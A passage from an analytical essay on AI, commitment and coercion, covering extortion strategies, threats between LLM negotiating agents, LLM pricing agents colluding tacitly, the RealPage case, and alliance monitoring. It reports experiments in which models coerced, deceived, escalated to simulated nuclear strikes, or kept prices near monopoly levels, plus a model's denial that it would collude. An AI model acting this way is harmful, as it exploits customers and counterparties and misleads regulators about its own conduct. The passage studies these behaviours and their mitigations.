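The harder problem is proving that the published code is the code that will run, and that its owner can't replace it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that such mutual transparency has yet to find practical uses. The difficulty of making binding commitments has probably protected weaker parties until now. Dafoe and colleagues observe that one party acting alone usually finds it hard to commit to a conditional course of action, and that most conditional commitments in society may need several parties' consent, as contracts do. Software that solved the problem would let a strong party bind itself to a precise threat without anyone else's consent.

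### Extortion in a repeated game

Extortion doesn't require a spoken threat or readable code if the players meet often enough. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described what are now called zero-determinant strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) defines them as strategies that let one player unilaterally enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs.

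An extortioner uses this to claim a fixed multiple of the other player's gains. Gains here means whatever a player averages above 1, the payoff when both defect. With an extortion factor of 3, the rule is

extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1).

One way to enforce it is to look only at the previous round and cooperate with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
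|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (about 85%) |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 (about 27%) |
| Neither cooperated | 0 |

Against an opponent who always cooperates, the extortioner stops cooperating with probability 4/26 and resumes with probability 7/26. Over time it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the opponent averages about 1.91 and the extortioner about 3.73. These are the payoffs from Ann's ultimatum. The opponent gains 0.91 above 1 and the extortioner gains 2.73, a ratio of one to three. Together they average 5.64 a round, less than the 6 they would get from full cooperation.

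If the opponent always defects, both players soon score 1 per round. Anything that raises the opponent's average score raises the extortioner's by three times as much. An opponent who learns to maximize its own score will therefore end up cooperating fully, which gives the extortioner the highest score it can get.

The first of two main replies is that extortion does badly once it becomes common. When two extortioners meet, each insists on three times the other's gains, which is possible only if neither gains anything. Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 2013 that extortion can help cooperation get started in a reasonably large population but doesn't last there.

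This reply is weaker when the extortioners and their targets belong to separate groups. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion does well in that case, and that it benefits the group that adapts more slowly. A large firm's pricing agent deals mainly with customers and rarely with copies of itself. If the firm never changes its policy and its customers quickly adapt to it, the firm has the advantage.

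The other reply is that people fight back. In 2014 Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had volunteers play against either extortionate or generous computer programs. The extortionate programs outscored every one of their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs did. Many people refused to cooperate fully, although this lowered their own earnings. At a factor of 3, the target loses fairly little by punishing the extortioner this way, since each point the target gives up takes three from the extortioner.

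An AI agent may lack this willingness to punish. If a customer's only instruction is to get the most money from each deal, the agent should accept 1.91 because it is more than 1. People who delegate their bargaining could lose a defence they would have used themselves, unless they tell the agent to refuse such offers.

### Committing to refuse

In the fishing example, the smaller company could bind itself to reject anything below 50. If the larger company knows this before making its threat, the threat is useless, because carrying it out would leave it with 10 instead of 50. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* suggests that AI systems may come to reject offers they consider unfair, because this makes them harder to exploit. They could learn to do this from competitive training or human examples, or their developers could build it in.

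Refusing to give in to a threat is harder for the weaker company, because a price war would cost it 40 and the larger company only 10. A large company that deals with fifty small ones can also fight one price war to convince the other forty-nine that its threats are real, while each small company has to make its refusal credible without having fought before. The small companies would do better to publicly commit to one rule for refusing threats and have all their agents follow it, since the larger company would then have to fight all of them.

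Each side now has a reason to commit before the other does. If the larger company has bound itself to demand 65 and the smaller to demand 50, their demands total 115, but only 100 is available. The talks fail and the price war begins, leaving the larger company with 10 and the smaller with −20. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that greater intelligence wouldn't reliably prevent this. Two very capable agents may have different but reasonable ideas of a fair split, or one may mistake the other's real threat for a bluff.

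Dafoe and colleagues' argument that gains in coercive skill cancel out is only partly reassuring here. Suppose either company can start a price war that costs itself 10 and its rival 40. If both commit to doing so if talks fail, a breakdown leaves each with −30, and Nash's rule again gives an even split. The threats don't change the terms of the deal, but they make a breakdown cost each company 50 more.

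### Threats between language models

Recent experiments suggest that threats between AI agents often backfire. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had pairs of AI assistants agree on a meeting time for their users. In some runs they told one assistant to use coercion and gave it tools for imposing costs on the other. That assistant got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly. But 44.7% of the coercive negotiations ended with no meeting at all. (That figure is an upper bound, because these runs allowed fewer turns than the others.)

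Assistants scored 1 for getting their preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable compromise, and 0 for no meeting. The coercive assistants averaged about 0.54, barely more than the 0.5 they would have scored by compromising every time. Assistants told to deceive did much better, getting their preferred time in 69.7% of runs and ending without a deal in only 13.4%.

Most of the coercive breakdowns involved one target model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Targets like this one offered a compromise instead of giving in, and the coercive assistant tended to hold out for more. These targets avoided bad terms but could still lose the meeting. The threatener's choice of model also mattered. Across all the study's settings, Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in only 17 of the 2,221 runs in which it was instructed to coerce, while models from several other companies threatened readily. A developer's training can therefore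 keep customers from using AI to coerce others, but only if they can't switch to another model.

The models conceded even less when the stakes were higher. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. The models never chose any of the eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

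In one war game, a target mistook a real threat for a bluff. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly signalled more force than it used. On the last turn before a deadline, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. No one could die in these games, so the results may be a poor guide to how the same models would handle a supply contract. Still, they are evidence against assuming that an agent will calmly accept 35 because the alternative is −20.

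Older models responded to threats erratically. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) used models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations. In early tests, some models seemed never to give in, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as to spend money on baking pizzas, as readily as to serious ones.

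One proposal is to make failed threats harmless. The target gives its agent a surrogate goal, an extra aim whose only purpose is to attract threats. For example, the agent might object as much to a rival burning $100 of its own money as to the rival spending $100 on hostile advertising. The rival can then threaten to burn money, and if the agent refuses and the rival follows through, the target loses nothing. In tests on 101 scenarios, telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked well, as did having it translate a threat against the surrogate goal into an ordinary threat before responding.

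Unlike a commitment to refuse, a surrogate goal doesn't reduce the threatener's chance of success, so the threatener has less reason to resist it. But the target gets no better terms. In the fishing example, a surrogate goal would prevent the damage from a price war but leave the split at 65–35.

### Better information and worse terms

Better information could also lead to fewer carried-out threats, though this may not benefit targets. Dafoe and colleagues cite a well-known argument that rational parties fail to cooperate only when they lack information or can't commit. If an AI system could tell a threatener exactly how much each target would concede, the threatener could demand that much and would never have to carry out a threat.

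Whether this helps the targets depends on who they are. Suppose an extortioner threatens restaurants with a campaign of fake reviews, which costs $1,000 to run. Vulnerable restaurants would each lose $4,000 and sturdy ones $1,000. Each restaurant will pay up to what it would lose, and the extortioner has committed to attacking any that refuse.

If half the restaurants are vulnerable and the extortioner can't tell which, it does best by demanding $4,000 from all of them. The vulnerable half pay, the sturdy half refuse and are attacked, and the extortioner makes an average of $1,500 per restaurant. With perfect information, it would demand $4,000 from the vulnerable restaurants and $1,000 from the sturdy ones, and make an average of $2,500. The attacks would stop, but every restaurant would lose as much as before, and the extortioner would keep all the savings.

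If only one restaurant in five is vulnerable, demanding $4,000 from everyone earns nothing on average, because the extortioner has to attack the other four. Without better information, it does best by asking everyone for $1,000, and all of them pay. With perfect information, it would still take $1,000 from the sturdy restaurants but $4,000 from the vulnerable ones. No attacks happen in either case, so a count of attacks would show no change, even though the vulnerable restaurants would pay four times as much.

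## Cheap monitoring and the stability of cartels

Just as an extortioner profits from knowing how much each target can pay, cartel members profit from knowing whether one of them has secretly broken the agreement. If they find out quickly, the agreement can last and customers keep paying higher prices. AI tools could make it cheap to check for such breaches.

### Secret price cuts

Cartel members usually find it easier to agree on a high price than to make everyone stick to it. *A Theory of Oligopoly*, a 1964 paper by the economist George Stigler, centers on this problem. When the other members charge the high price, any one member can win a lot of business by charging a little less, provided the others don't notice. Members who cheat therefore tend to hide the cut in a rebate, free delivery or generous credit.

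Rivals who can't see these discounts have to guess from their own sales. If a concrete supplier loses three customers in a month, a rival may have undercut it, or the customers may have had less to build. Stigler thought public tenders were ideal for catching cheats, because officials open the bids and announce every bidder's price. A large buyer who negotiates in private is much harder for a cartel to handle, since one secret discount can win a huge order.

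Poor information also leads to price wars when nobody has cheated. In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter showed that a cartel whose members see only a noisy signal of each other's behavior must sometimes start such a war, because if it never punished signs of cheating, all its members would cheat. Better data would prevent many of these wars.

Software can already collect every advertised price in a market each hour, but those prices leave out rebates. To catch rebates, a cartel needs to see its members' invoices, which they won't want to show each other. A confidential auditor like the fishing companies' auditor could check the invoices instead.

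### How fast the cartel must react

A simple model shows how much the speed of detection matters. Suppose a cartel member earns C per period while everyone charges the high price, and a larger amount, D, while it secretly undercuts the others. After a detection lag of L periods, the others discover the cut and compete normally from then on, which leaves the member with N per period, less than C. The member's discount factor, δ, is the value it puts on a dollar of profit next period compared with a dollar now.

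Loyalty is worth C / (1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings D for L periods and N ever after, which is worth

[D(1 − δ^L) + Nδ^L] / (1 − δ).

The member stays loyal if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Cancelling 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition

δ^L ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

The fraction is what a cheating firm gains in each period before discovery, divided by how much its profit falls once the others respond.

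*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives figures from a simulated market with four sellers. Each earns 0.20 per period at the monopoly price of 2.05 and 0.08 under normal competition. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. The fraction is then 0.14 / 0.26, or about 0.54.

| Detection lag | Lowest discount factor that keeps a member loyal |
|---|---|
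| 1 period | 0.54 |
| 4 periods | 0.86 |
| 12 periods | 0.95 |

(A cut to about 1.61 would pay the cheat slightly better, and would raise the fraction to 0.56.)

Interest rates alone rarely make a firm impatient enough for a delay in detecting cheating to matter. A firm that discounts the future at 10% a year would keep to the agreement even if its rivals took six years to notice a price cut. But cartels also end for other reasons, such as a new competitor, a recession or a police raid, and a member that expects the cartel to end soon has less to lose by cheating. If the cartel has a 10% chance of collapsing each month for such reasons, the monthly discount factor is about 0.9, and the cartel can survive a lag of at most five months.

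Rivals may also miss a price cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the condition for a lag of one period and add the probability that a rival detects a cut. With Lee's profits, a member needs a discount factor of at least 0.54 if detection is certain, 0.70 if the chance is one in two, and 0.92 if it is one in ten. A tool that raises the chance of detection from one in ten to near certainty would let much less patient firms collude.

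### Concrete and petrol

In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual suppliers of ready-mixed concrete actually charged in three regions. Suppliers had been giving customers confidential discounts, and the authority hoped that publication would help buyers shop around. Within a year, average prices for the published grades rose by 15–20%. In a 1997 study, the economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard found little sign that a building boom or a capacity shortage explained the rise, and concluded that publication had weakened competition. This was only one episode in one industry, but Stigler's argument would predict it.

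German petrol stations have had to report their price changes to a public database since 2013, so their rivals could see a cut almost at once. Pricing software became widely available a few years later. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied its effect in 2024. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did. (The economists had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices.)

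The software probably helped stations respond to price cuts faster rather than discover them, since the prices were already public. In the model, faster responses matter just as much as faster discovery, because a cheat keeps earning D until its rivals act.

### RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued it, and they later added several large landlords to the case. The government alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, and that its products AIRM and YieldStar used the pooled data to recommend rents. In a July 2026 filing, the department argued that landlords' use of the software had "the likely effect of aligning their pricing processes" and that the landlords understood this. Landlords could align their prices this way without speaking to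 each other, because each only had to sign up with RealPage, knowing that its competitors had done the same.

Pooled leases contain the information about secret discounts that Stigler's cartels lacked. A landlord can undercut its advertised rent by offering a free month, but the lease records that discount. The government also objected to software features that, it said, limited rent cuts and pushed competing landlords towards similar prices.

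RealPage denied breaking the law. It said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations, that it aggregated and anonymised the data, and that the software reduced rents and vacancies by often recommending lower rents to fill empty flats. The freedom to reject recommendations does distinguish RealPage from a cartel with an enforcer. But landlords might still coordinate without one, because those who expect their competitors to follow the same advice may not want to reject it.

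The two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the settlement is meant to keep competitively sensitive information out of the software's rent-setting and end practices that align competitors' prices. RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to generate recommendations. It can train its models on such data only if the data are at least twelve months old, and the models can't estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, accept a court-appointed monitor, and help the government with its case against the landlords. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

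The twelve-month rule lengthens the detection lag. With the lag counted in months, a would-be cartel that relies on this data moves from the first row of the table to the last. But landlords' software can still track advertised rents daily.

The settlement is final. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reported on 1 May 2026 that the government had defended the settlement against criticism from a group that favours stricter enforcement. The judge approved it later that month, according to Law360's running record of the case, *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc* (2024). A later U.S. Department of Justice filing also describes the RealPage judgment as "entered".

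The cases against landlords have continued. LivCor agreed to pay $7 million to nine states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The federal government filed a proposed judgment for Willow Bridge in July and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, one for Pinnacle in September. Because RealPage settled, no trial tested how much its software had raised rents.

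### Pricing agents that never talk

Sellers can also keep prices high by watching and responding to each other's prices, without sharing data or making an agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion. Several groups have tested whether language models do it, mostly in the same simulated market. Each period, all the sellers set their prices at once, and customers choose between similar products or buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47, at which neither could earn more that period by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92.

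Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in this market and told each to maximise its long-run profit. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion. Fish and colleagues tested two prompts, running the market 21 times with each, for 300 periods per run. Prices settled above the competitive level under both. The first prompt told the agents not to undermine profitability, and profits came close to those of a monopolist. The second said that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales, but prices still averaged 1.69. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and prices averaged 1.79.

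The agents wrote plans for themselves, so Fish and colleagues could look there for the cause. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of a monopolist's markup.

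This shows that the plans affected prices, but there is less evidence that the agents punished each other for undercutting. With the more collusive prompt, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent responded by cutting its own by only about 1 cent in the next period. If the rival kept its price down, the estimates imply that the agent's cut would eventually reach about 2 cents. That would do little to deter cheating, although a larger cut by the rival might have provoked a stronger reaction.

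Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested monitoring more directly. At first, the agents saw a full record of past prices, including the rival's, and charged about as much as a monopolist. Hiding the rival's prices brought prices roughly halfway down to the competitive level, and so did replacing the full record with a summary. When the researchers combined both changes with less frequent updates and had the agents choose a range of prices instead of one, only 13% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels remained. They ran each version five times and the runs varied widely, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

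In another market, where the sellers' products were identical, consumers kept 15% of the gains from trade when the agents had full records and 95% when they had only summaries without rivals' prices. (The second group also updated its prices much less often.)

Hiding prices did not always restore competition. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, because the rival kept charging them. The market price averaged 0.26 near the end of that run, compared with 0.36, the highest price allowed, in a run where both agents could see prices. The competitive price was at most about 0.13.

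### Variety and more sellers

Critics reply that real markets have more than two sellers and that the sellers use different software. Keppo and colleagues tested this objection with DeepSeek-R1 agents, running each version of the market ten times for up to 1,000 periods. They told "patient" agents to value future profit highly and "impatient" agents to ignore it.

| Sellers | Price compared with 1.47 |
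|---|---|
| Two patient agents with the same model and data | 22% higher |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% higher |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 7% higher |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% higher |
| A patient agent and an older type of learning algorithm | 2–8% higher |
| Three patient agents | 36% higher |
| Four patient agents | 11% higher |
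| Five patient agents | 3% higher |

Unequal data and patience each weakened collusion, as the theoretical model predicts. Unequal model size had little effect on collusion because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price. A gap in capability therefore does not protect customers as a gap in information might.

The figures for larger groups make competition look stronger than it was, because Keppo and colleagues compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join. With four sellers it is 1.33, so their average price of 1.63 was 23% above the competitive price. With five it is about 1.31, so their price was 15% above it, rather than the 3% calculated from 1.47. Even 15% is a low estimate, since for five sellers Keppo and colleagues used the lowest of the five prices in the final period.

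A newer model also colluded more. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. When the agents had unequal data, the markup fell only to 42%, still above what a monopolist would charge. The researchers ran each of these tests only five times, but the results suggest that restricting data may protect customers less as models improve.

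Lee varied the markets by using models from different companies. Each market had four sellers, drawn from the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to a minimum. Lee tested 11 combinations, running each 20 times for 200 periods. Markets with only Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT markets captured none, but their customers didn't benefit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

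Mixing the models had no consistent effect. Two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92% of the extra profit, more than either model did alone. With one agent from each company, the figure was 2%, and half of those runs ended near the competitive level. Across all mixed markets, collusion was slightly lower than in unmixed ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Lee also found that the seller that kept prices up gained less than some of its rivals. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and tended to settle at a higher price than the other models. But in markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents averaged 1.85 and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. That 6-cent gap gave each DeepSeek agent an advantage worth about a quarter of what a seller could gain from monopoly. In the mixed pairs, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. A regulator that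 looked for the largest winner would therefore tend to find a follower, since the firm leading prices up gained relatively little.

After the first 30 periods, Gemini's agents cut their price only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut them, and Claude's agents did so 18% of the time. Prices stayed high largely because the agents had mostly stopped reacting, so Stigler's account of detection and punishment explains these markets poorly. Such a truce should be easy to exploit, because a firm that noticed the lack of reaction could undercut its rivals heavily and face little retaliation.

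Firms choose their own software, so their incentives shape the mix of models in a market. If all firms earn more when they use the same system, they have a reason to converge on it. But each firm also has a reason to buy an agent that undercuts the others. Bichler and colleagues found that one version of their agent took 71–72% of total profits when competing with older learning algorithms, mostly by charging less. Competition to own the best undercutting agent could help customers, unless the firms agree not to compete this way.

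### Monitoring by buyers and regulators

Buyers can use AI to watch prices too. If their agents compare every seller and switch for a small saving, a firm that cuts its price wins far more business. Suppose this raises the cheat's profit in the four-seller market from 0.34 to 0.60. The discount factor needed to sustain the cartel at a lag of one period then rises from 0.54 to 0.77, so fewer cartels would hold. Buyers' agents can also negotiate private discounts, which cartels find hardest to detect.

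The Danish case shows why it matters who receives the information. A regulator could collect invoices and keep them confidential, instead of showing every supplier what its rivals charge. It is harder to help buyers without helping sellers, since a seller can always pose as a buyer. And if all the sellers have given an auditor access to their invoices, none of them can keep a discount secret.

Regulators could use the same software to scan for suspicious prices, but they could find them and still have no case. As Lee notes, competition law generally requires proof of an agreement, and two pricing agents that follow each other's prices may never make one.

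Changing what the agents are told may help, though the evidence is mixed. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not all the way to the competitive level. Charging the agents expected damages that grew with the harm to customers brought prices close to that level. Adding an active new competitor worked best.

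Keppo and colleagues found that telling two GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion brought their prices almost down to cost. But Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. Regulators would struggle to verify a firm's prompts anyway, and they couldn't rely on asking the model instead. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not.

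### When the members want an enforcer

Differences in software and instructions, along with limited data, hinder collusion between agents that have no agreement. Firms that want a cartel can remove these obstacles by choosing the same software, giving it the same instructions and pooling their invoices. They could also appoint someone to enforce the deal.

Some cartels have hired an outside firm to help run them. AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich, organised meetings for makers of organic peroxides, which are chemicals used in plastics, and collected and checked their sales figures. The European Commission fined it a symbolic €1,000 for this in 2003, and €348,000 in 2009 for its part in cartels for other plastics additives. An AI auditor could check the figures more cheaply and, if it deleted the invoices afterwards, leave less evidence. But each member would still know about the cartel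 and could confess in return for a lower fine, and competition authorities rely heavily on such confessions.

An enforcer can also punish cheating without a price war. Each member could leave a deposit, from which the enforcer would take a fine if that member undercut the others, while the cartel carried on as before. In the four-seller market, cheating brings an extra 0.14 per period. With a discount factor of 0.8 and detection after four periods, the threat of a price war would not keep members loyal, because that requires a discount factor of at least 0.86 (see the table). A fine of about 1.01, or roughly five periods of cartel profit, would be enough. If the auditor catches the cheating after one period, the fine needs to be only 0.175, less than one period's profit. With fast detection, even a poor member could therefore afford the deposit.

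Ordinary cartels can't easily require deposits that members forfeit if they cheat, because courts won't enforce an illegal contract and a member may not trust its rivals to hold the money. Software that controlled the deposits and paid out automatically would reduce both problems. It would still have to determine correctly whether a member had cheated, and a member that lost its money could sue or go to the police. Governments that agree to limit their oil exports also need an enforcer, but they have no competition authority above them.

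If every landlord in a city belongs to the cartel, tenants can't escape its terms by moving within the city, and they can't contest an agreement they don't know about. Together, the landlords then dominate the tenants, even if each landlord alone has little power. Cheating by members used to limit how long this domination could last, and an enforcer that stops the cheating removes that limit.

Members may also lose some of their own freedom. A small firm might join willingly, then find that the largest members have lowered its quota or that the enforcer's owner has raised the fee. Without the enforcer, the firm could quietly cut its price in response. But because the auditor can see its invoices and it could lose its deposit, it would have to accept the new terms or pay to leave.

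## Alliances, blocs and the enforcement of a leader's terms

When states form a cartel, the strongest member often enforces its terms. In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia cut its own oil exports to keep prices up, while other members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, sold more than their quotas allowed. In late 1985 it stopped limiting its exports. The price of oil fell by more than half within a year, and the members agreed on new quotas.

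A leading state can also pay its partners, as the United States did when it helped rebuild Western Europe under the Marshall Plan. It can punish close allies too. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956 to retake the Suez Canal, the United States refused to help defend the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. A leader can also exclude states from markets, technology or protection. AI tools could help it target these rewards and penalties more precisely by showing which states have kept their promises.

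### Alliance, club or hegemonic bloc

Groups of states that look alike on paper can work very differently.

| Arrangement | What it does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive alliance | Members promise to help each other against an attack | Would the members' duties lapse if nobody threatened them? |
| Club that supplies a public good | Members pay for something outsiders can also use, such as safe sea lanes | Are outsiders at least as well off as before the club formed? |
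| Hegemonic bloc | A leader sets lasting rules for the other members | Are members unable either to change a rule the leader wants or to leave at a bearable cost? |

One group can pass more than one test. NATO and the Warsaw Pact both described themselves as defensive alliances. In 1966 France pulled its forces out of NATO's joint command and told the allies to remove their bases, and they moved NATO's headquarters to Belgium. The Warsaw Pact was a hegemonic bloc despite what its treaty said. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving, Soviet troops overthrew its government within days.

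### Why weaker states go along

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Great Depression lasted so long partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. Hegemonic stability theory, which grew out of this idea, holds that a dominant state may maintain open markets and a sound currency because it gains so much from them, and that smaller states benefit while contributing little. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane agreed that a leader can help create such an order but argued that the order can outlast the leader's decline. Members have reason to keep international institutions, he argued, because through them they learn what other members are doing and find new agreements easier to reach.

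Duncan Snidal pointed out in 1985 that a leading state strong enough to provide order alone is often strong enough to make others contribute to it, possibly more than the order is worth to them.

Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) shifted attention from whether states cooperate to which deal they choose. Suppose two countries need a common technical standard. Standard X gives the first country a payoff of 3 and the second 2, standard Y gives them 2 and 3, and failing to agree gives both nothing. Both countries prefer either standard to none, but they disagree about which is better, and better communication won't resolve that. Krasner argued that power determines the choice. A strong state can decide who takes part, move first so that the others have to adapt, or change the payoffs by linking the issue to something else. In satellite imaging, the few states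 with the technology did as they liked. Poorer countries got more of what they wanted over radio frequencies, because they had votes in the International Telecommunication Union and could interfere with other countries' signals.

In Krasner's example both countries still gain from agreeing. Lloyd Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), described how a state can join an agreement freely and end up worse off than before anyone proposed it. This happens when a core group can go ahead alone, and by doing so removes the old status quo from everyone's options. Take two large countries and a small one:

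| Outcome | Each large country | Small country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Bloc of the two large countries | 14 | 5 | 33 |
| Bloc of all three | 16 | 7 | 39 |

The small country loses trade if the two large countries form a bloc without it. It would prefer no bloc but can't prevent one, so it joins and gets 7 instead of 5. The large countries haven't threatened it, because they gain from forming the bloc whether or not it joins. They could compensate it for its loss of 3 and still be better off than before, but they don't need to, since it will join without compensation.

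Easier monitoring takes away the small country's power to block the bloc, even if nobody monitors the small country. Suppose the figures assume that each large country spends 1 on checking that its partners follow the rules. If each had to spend 6 instead, a bloc of just the two large countries would leave each with only 9, less than the 10 it already has. The small country could then prevent the bloc by refusing to join. When checking takes only 1, the two large countries gain from a bloc without the small country, so its refusal doesn't stop them.

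Gruber's main cases were the European Monetary System and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). After the United States and Canada signed their own trade deal in 1988, Mexico could no longer choose the earlier situation, in which neither country had privileged access to the other's market. But Mexico's government also wanted a treaty that would make its market reforms hard to reverse, and may have preferred NAFTA to the old status quo. Gruber's argument is hard to prove for any particular country because it depends on what the government would have chosen in a situation that no longer exists.

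### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, although its terms are openly unequal. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check all the nuclear material in their civilian programmes. The five don't have to accept these checks, though each has volunteered some sites for them. In return for the other members' commitments, the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

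*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) treats the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as collusion between the superpowers to keep all other states from getting nuclear weapons, rather than as the usual bargain between states with the weapons and states without them. Each superpower feared that the other's allies would build nuclear weapons, and each had influence over its own allies. The drafting history fits this reading. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts, in which disarmament appeared only in the preamble.

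They also disciplined their own allies. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for weapons. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger South Korea's whole relationship with the United States, and South Korea, which relied on American troops for its defence, cancelled it.

However, most non-nuclear members never wanted a bomb and had good reason to fear a neighbour with one. Ireland, which had no superpower's interests to protect, began the campaign for such a treaty at the United Nations in 1958. Non-nuclear states also got the disarmament promise moved into a binding article and limited the treaty to 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it.

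Both readings can be true, since two superpowers can collude on a rule that most other states also want. For those states the treaty resembles a club more than Gruber's bloc, because they prefer it to having no treaty. India fits Gruber's case better. It refused to sign, and after it tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main suppliers shut it out of most nuclear trade until 2008. When the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, the non-nuclear states gave up the threat to let it expire, which was their best means of holding the five to their promise to disarm. The five still have nuclear weapons, and the duty to accept inspections is as unequal as it was in 1970.

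### Watching allies

Allies often soften terms they dislike by enforcing them half-heartedly. How far they can do this depends on their chance of being caught. Suppose a leader can credibly impose a penalty of 10 and detects one breach in five. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so an ally that considers only its own losses will ignore any rule if following it means a loss of more than 2. If the leader detects four breaches in five, it can enforce rules that impose a loss of up to 8. Better monitoring lets the leader demand more without making a new threat. Faster detection also helps, as it does in a cartel.

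AI would probably help most with enforcing sanctions. A tanker carrying banned oil may switch off its position transponder and transfer the oil to another ship at sea. An AI system can compare satellite images with transponder signals, identify ships that have stopped transmitting, and search company registers for their owners. It can also look for unusual trade patterns. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, exports from several European countries to Kyrgyzstan jumped, and officials suspected that many of the goods went on to Russia. Software that read customs declarations as they came in could flag such a jump within days.

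Export controls on AI chips require similar work. The leader has to know where each chip went, who owns the data centre and who is renting its computing power. Shippers, customs offices and cloud companies in many countries hold records of all this, but few governments have the staff to compare them.

Allies can disagree about what counts toward a spending pledge. In 2025 NATO's members agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035. Up to 1.5 points of that can go on things like infrastructure, and Italian politicians suggested counting a planned bridge to Sicily. An AI system could read all 32 members' budgets and contracts and apply a single definition to them, but that would give a good deal of power to whoever wrote the definition.

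Allies may also want this monitoring. A country that stops its firms from selling to a rival loses business to any ally that lets its firms keep selling, so it gains if someone catches allies that break the ban. Keohane's argument also suggests that members who can easily check on each other will need a leader less. The important question is whether the leader accepts the same checks, because a leader that doesn't is in the same position as the harbour owner who exempted its own fleet.

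Detection also doesn't guarantee punishment. During the 1980s American officials knew a great deal about Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, but they kept sending aid because they needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. AI monitoring would have made no difference to that decision. Washington cut off most of the aid in 1990, after the Soviet troops had left.

### Pax Silica

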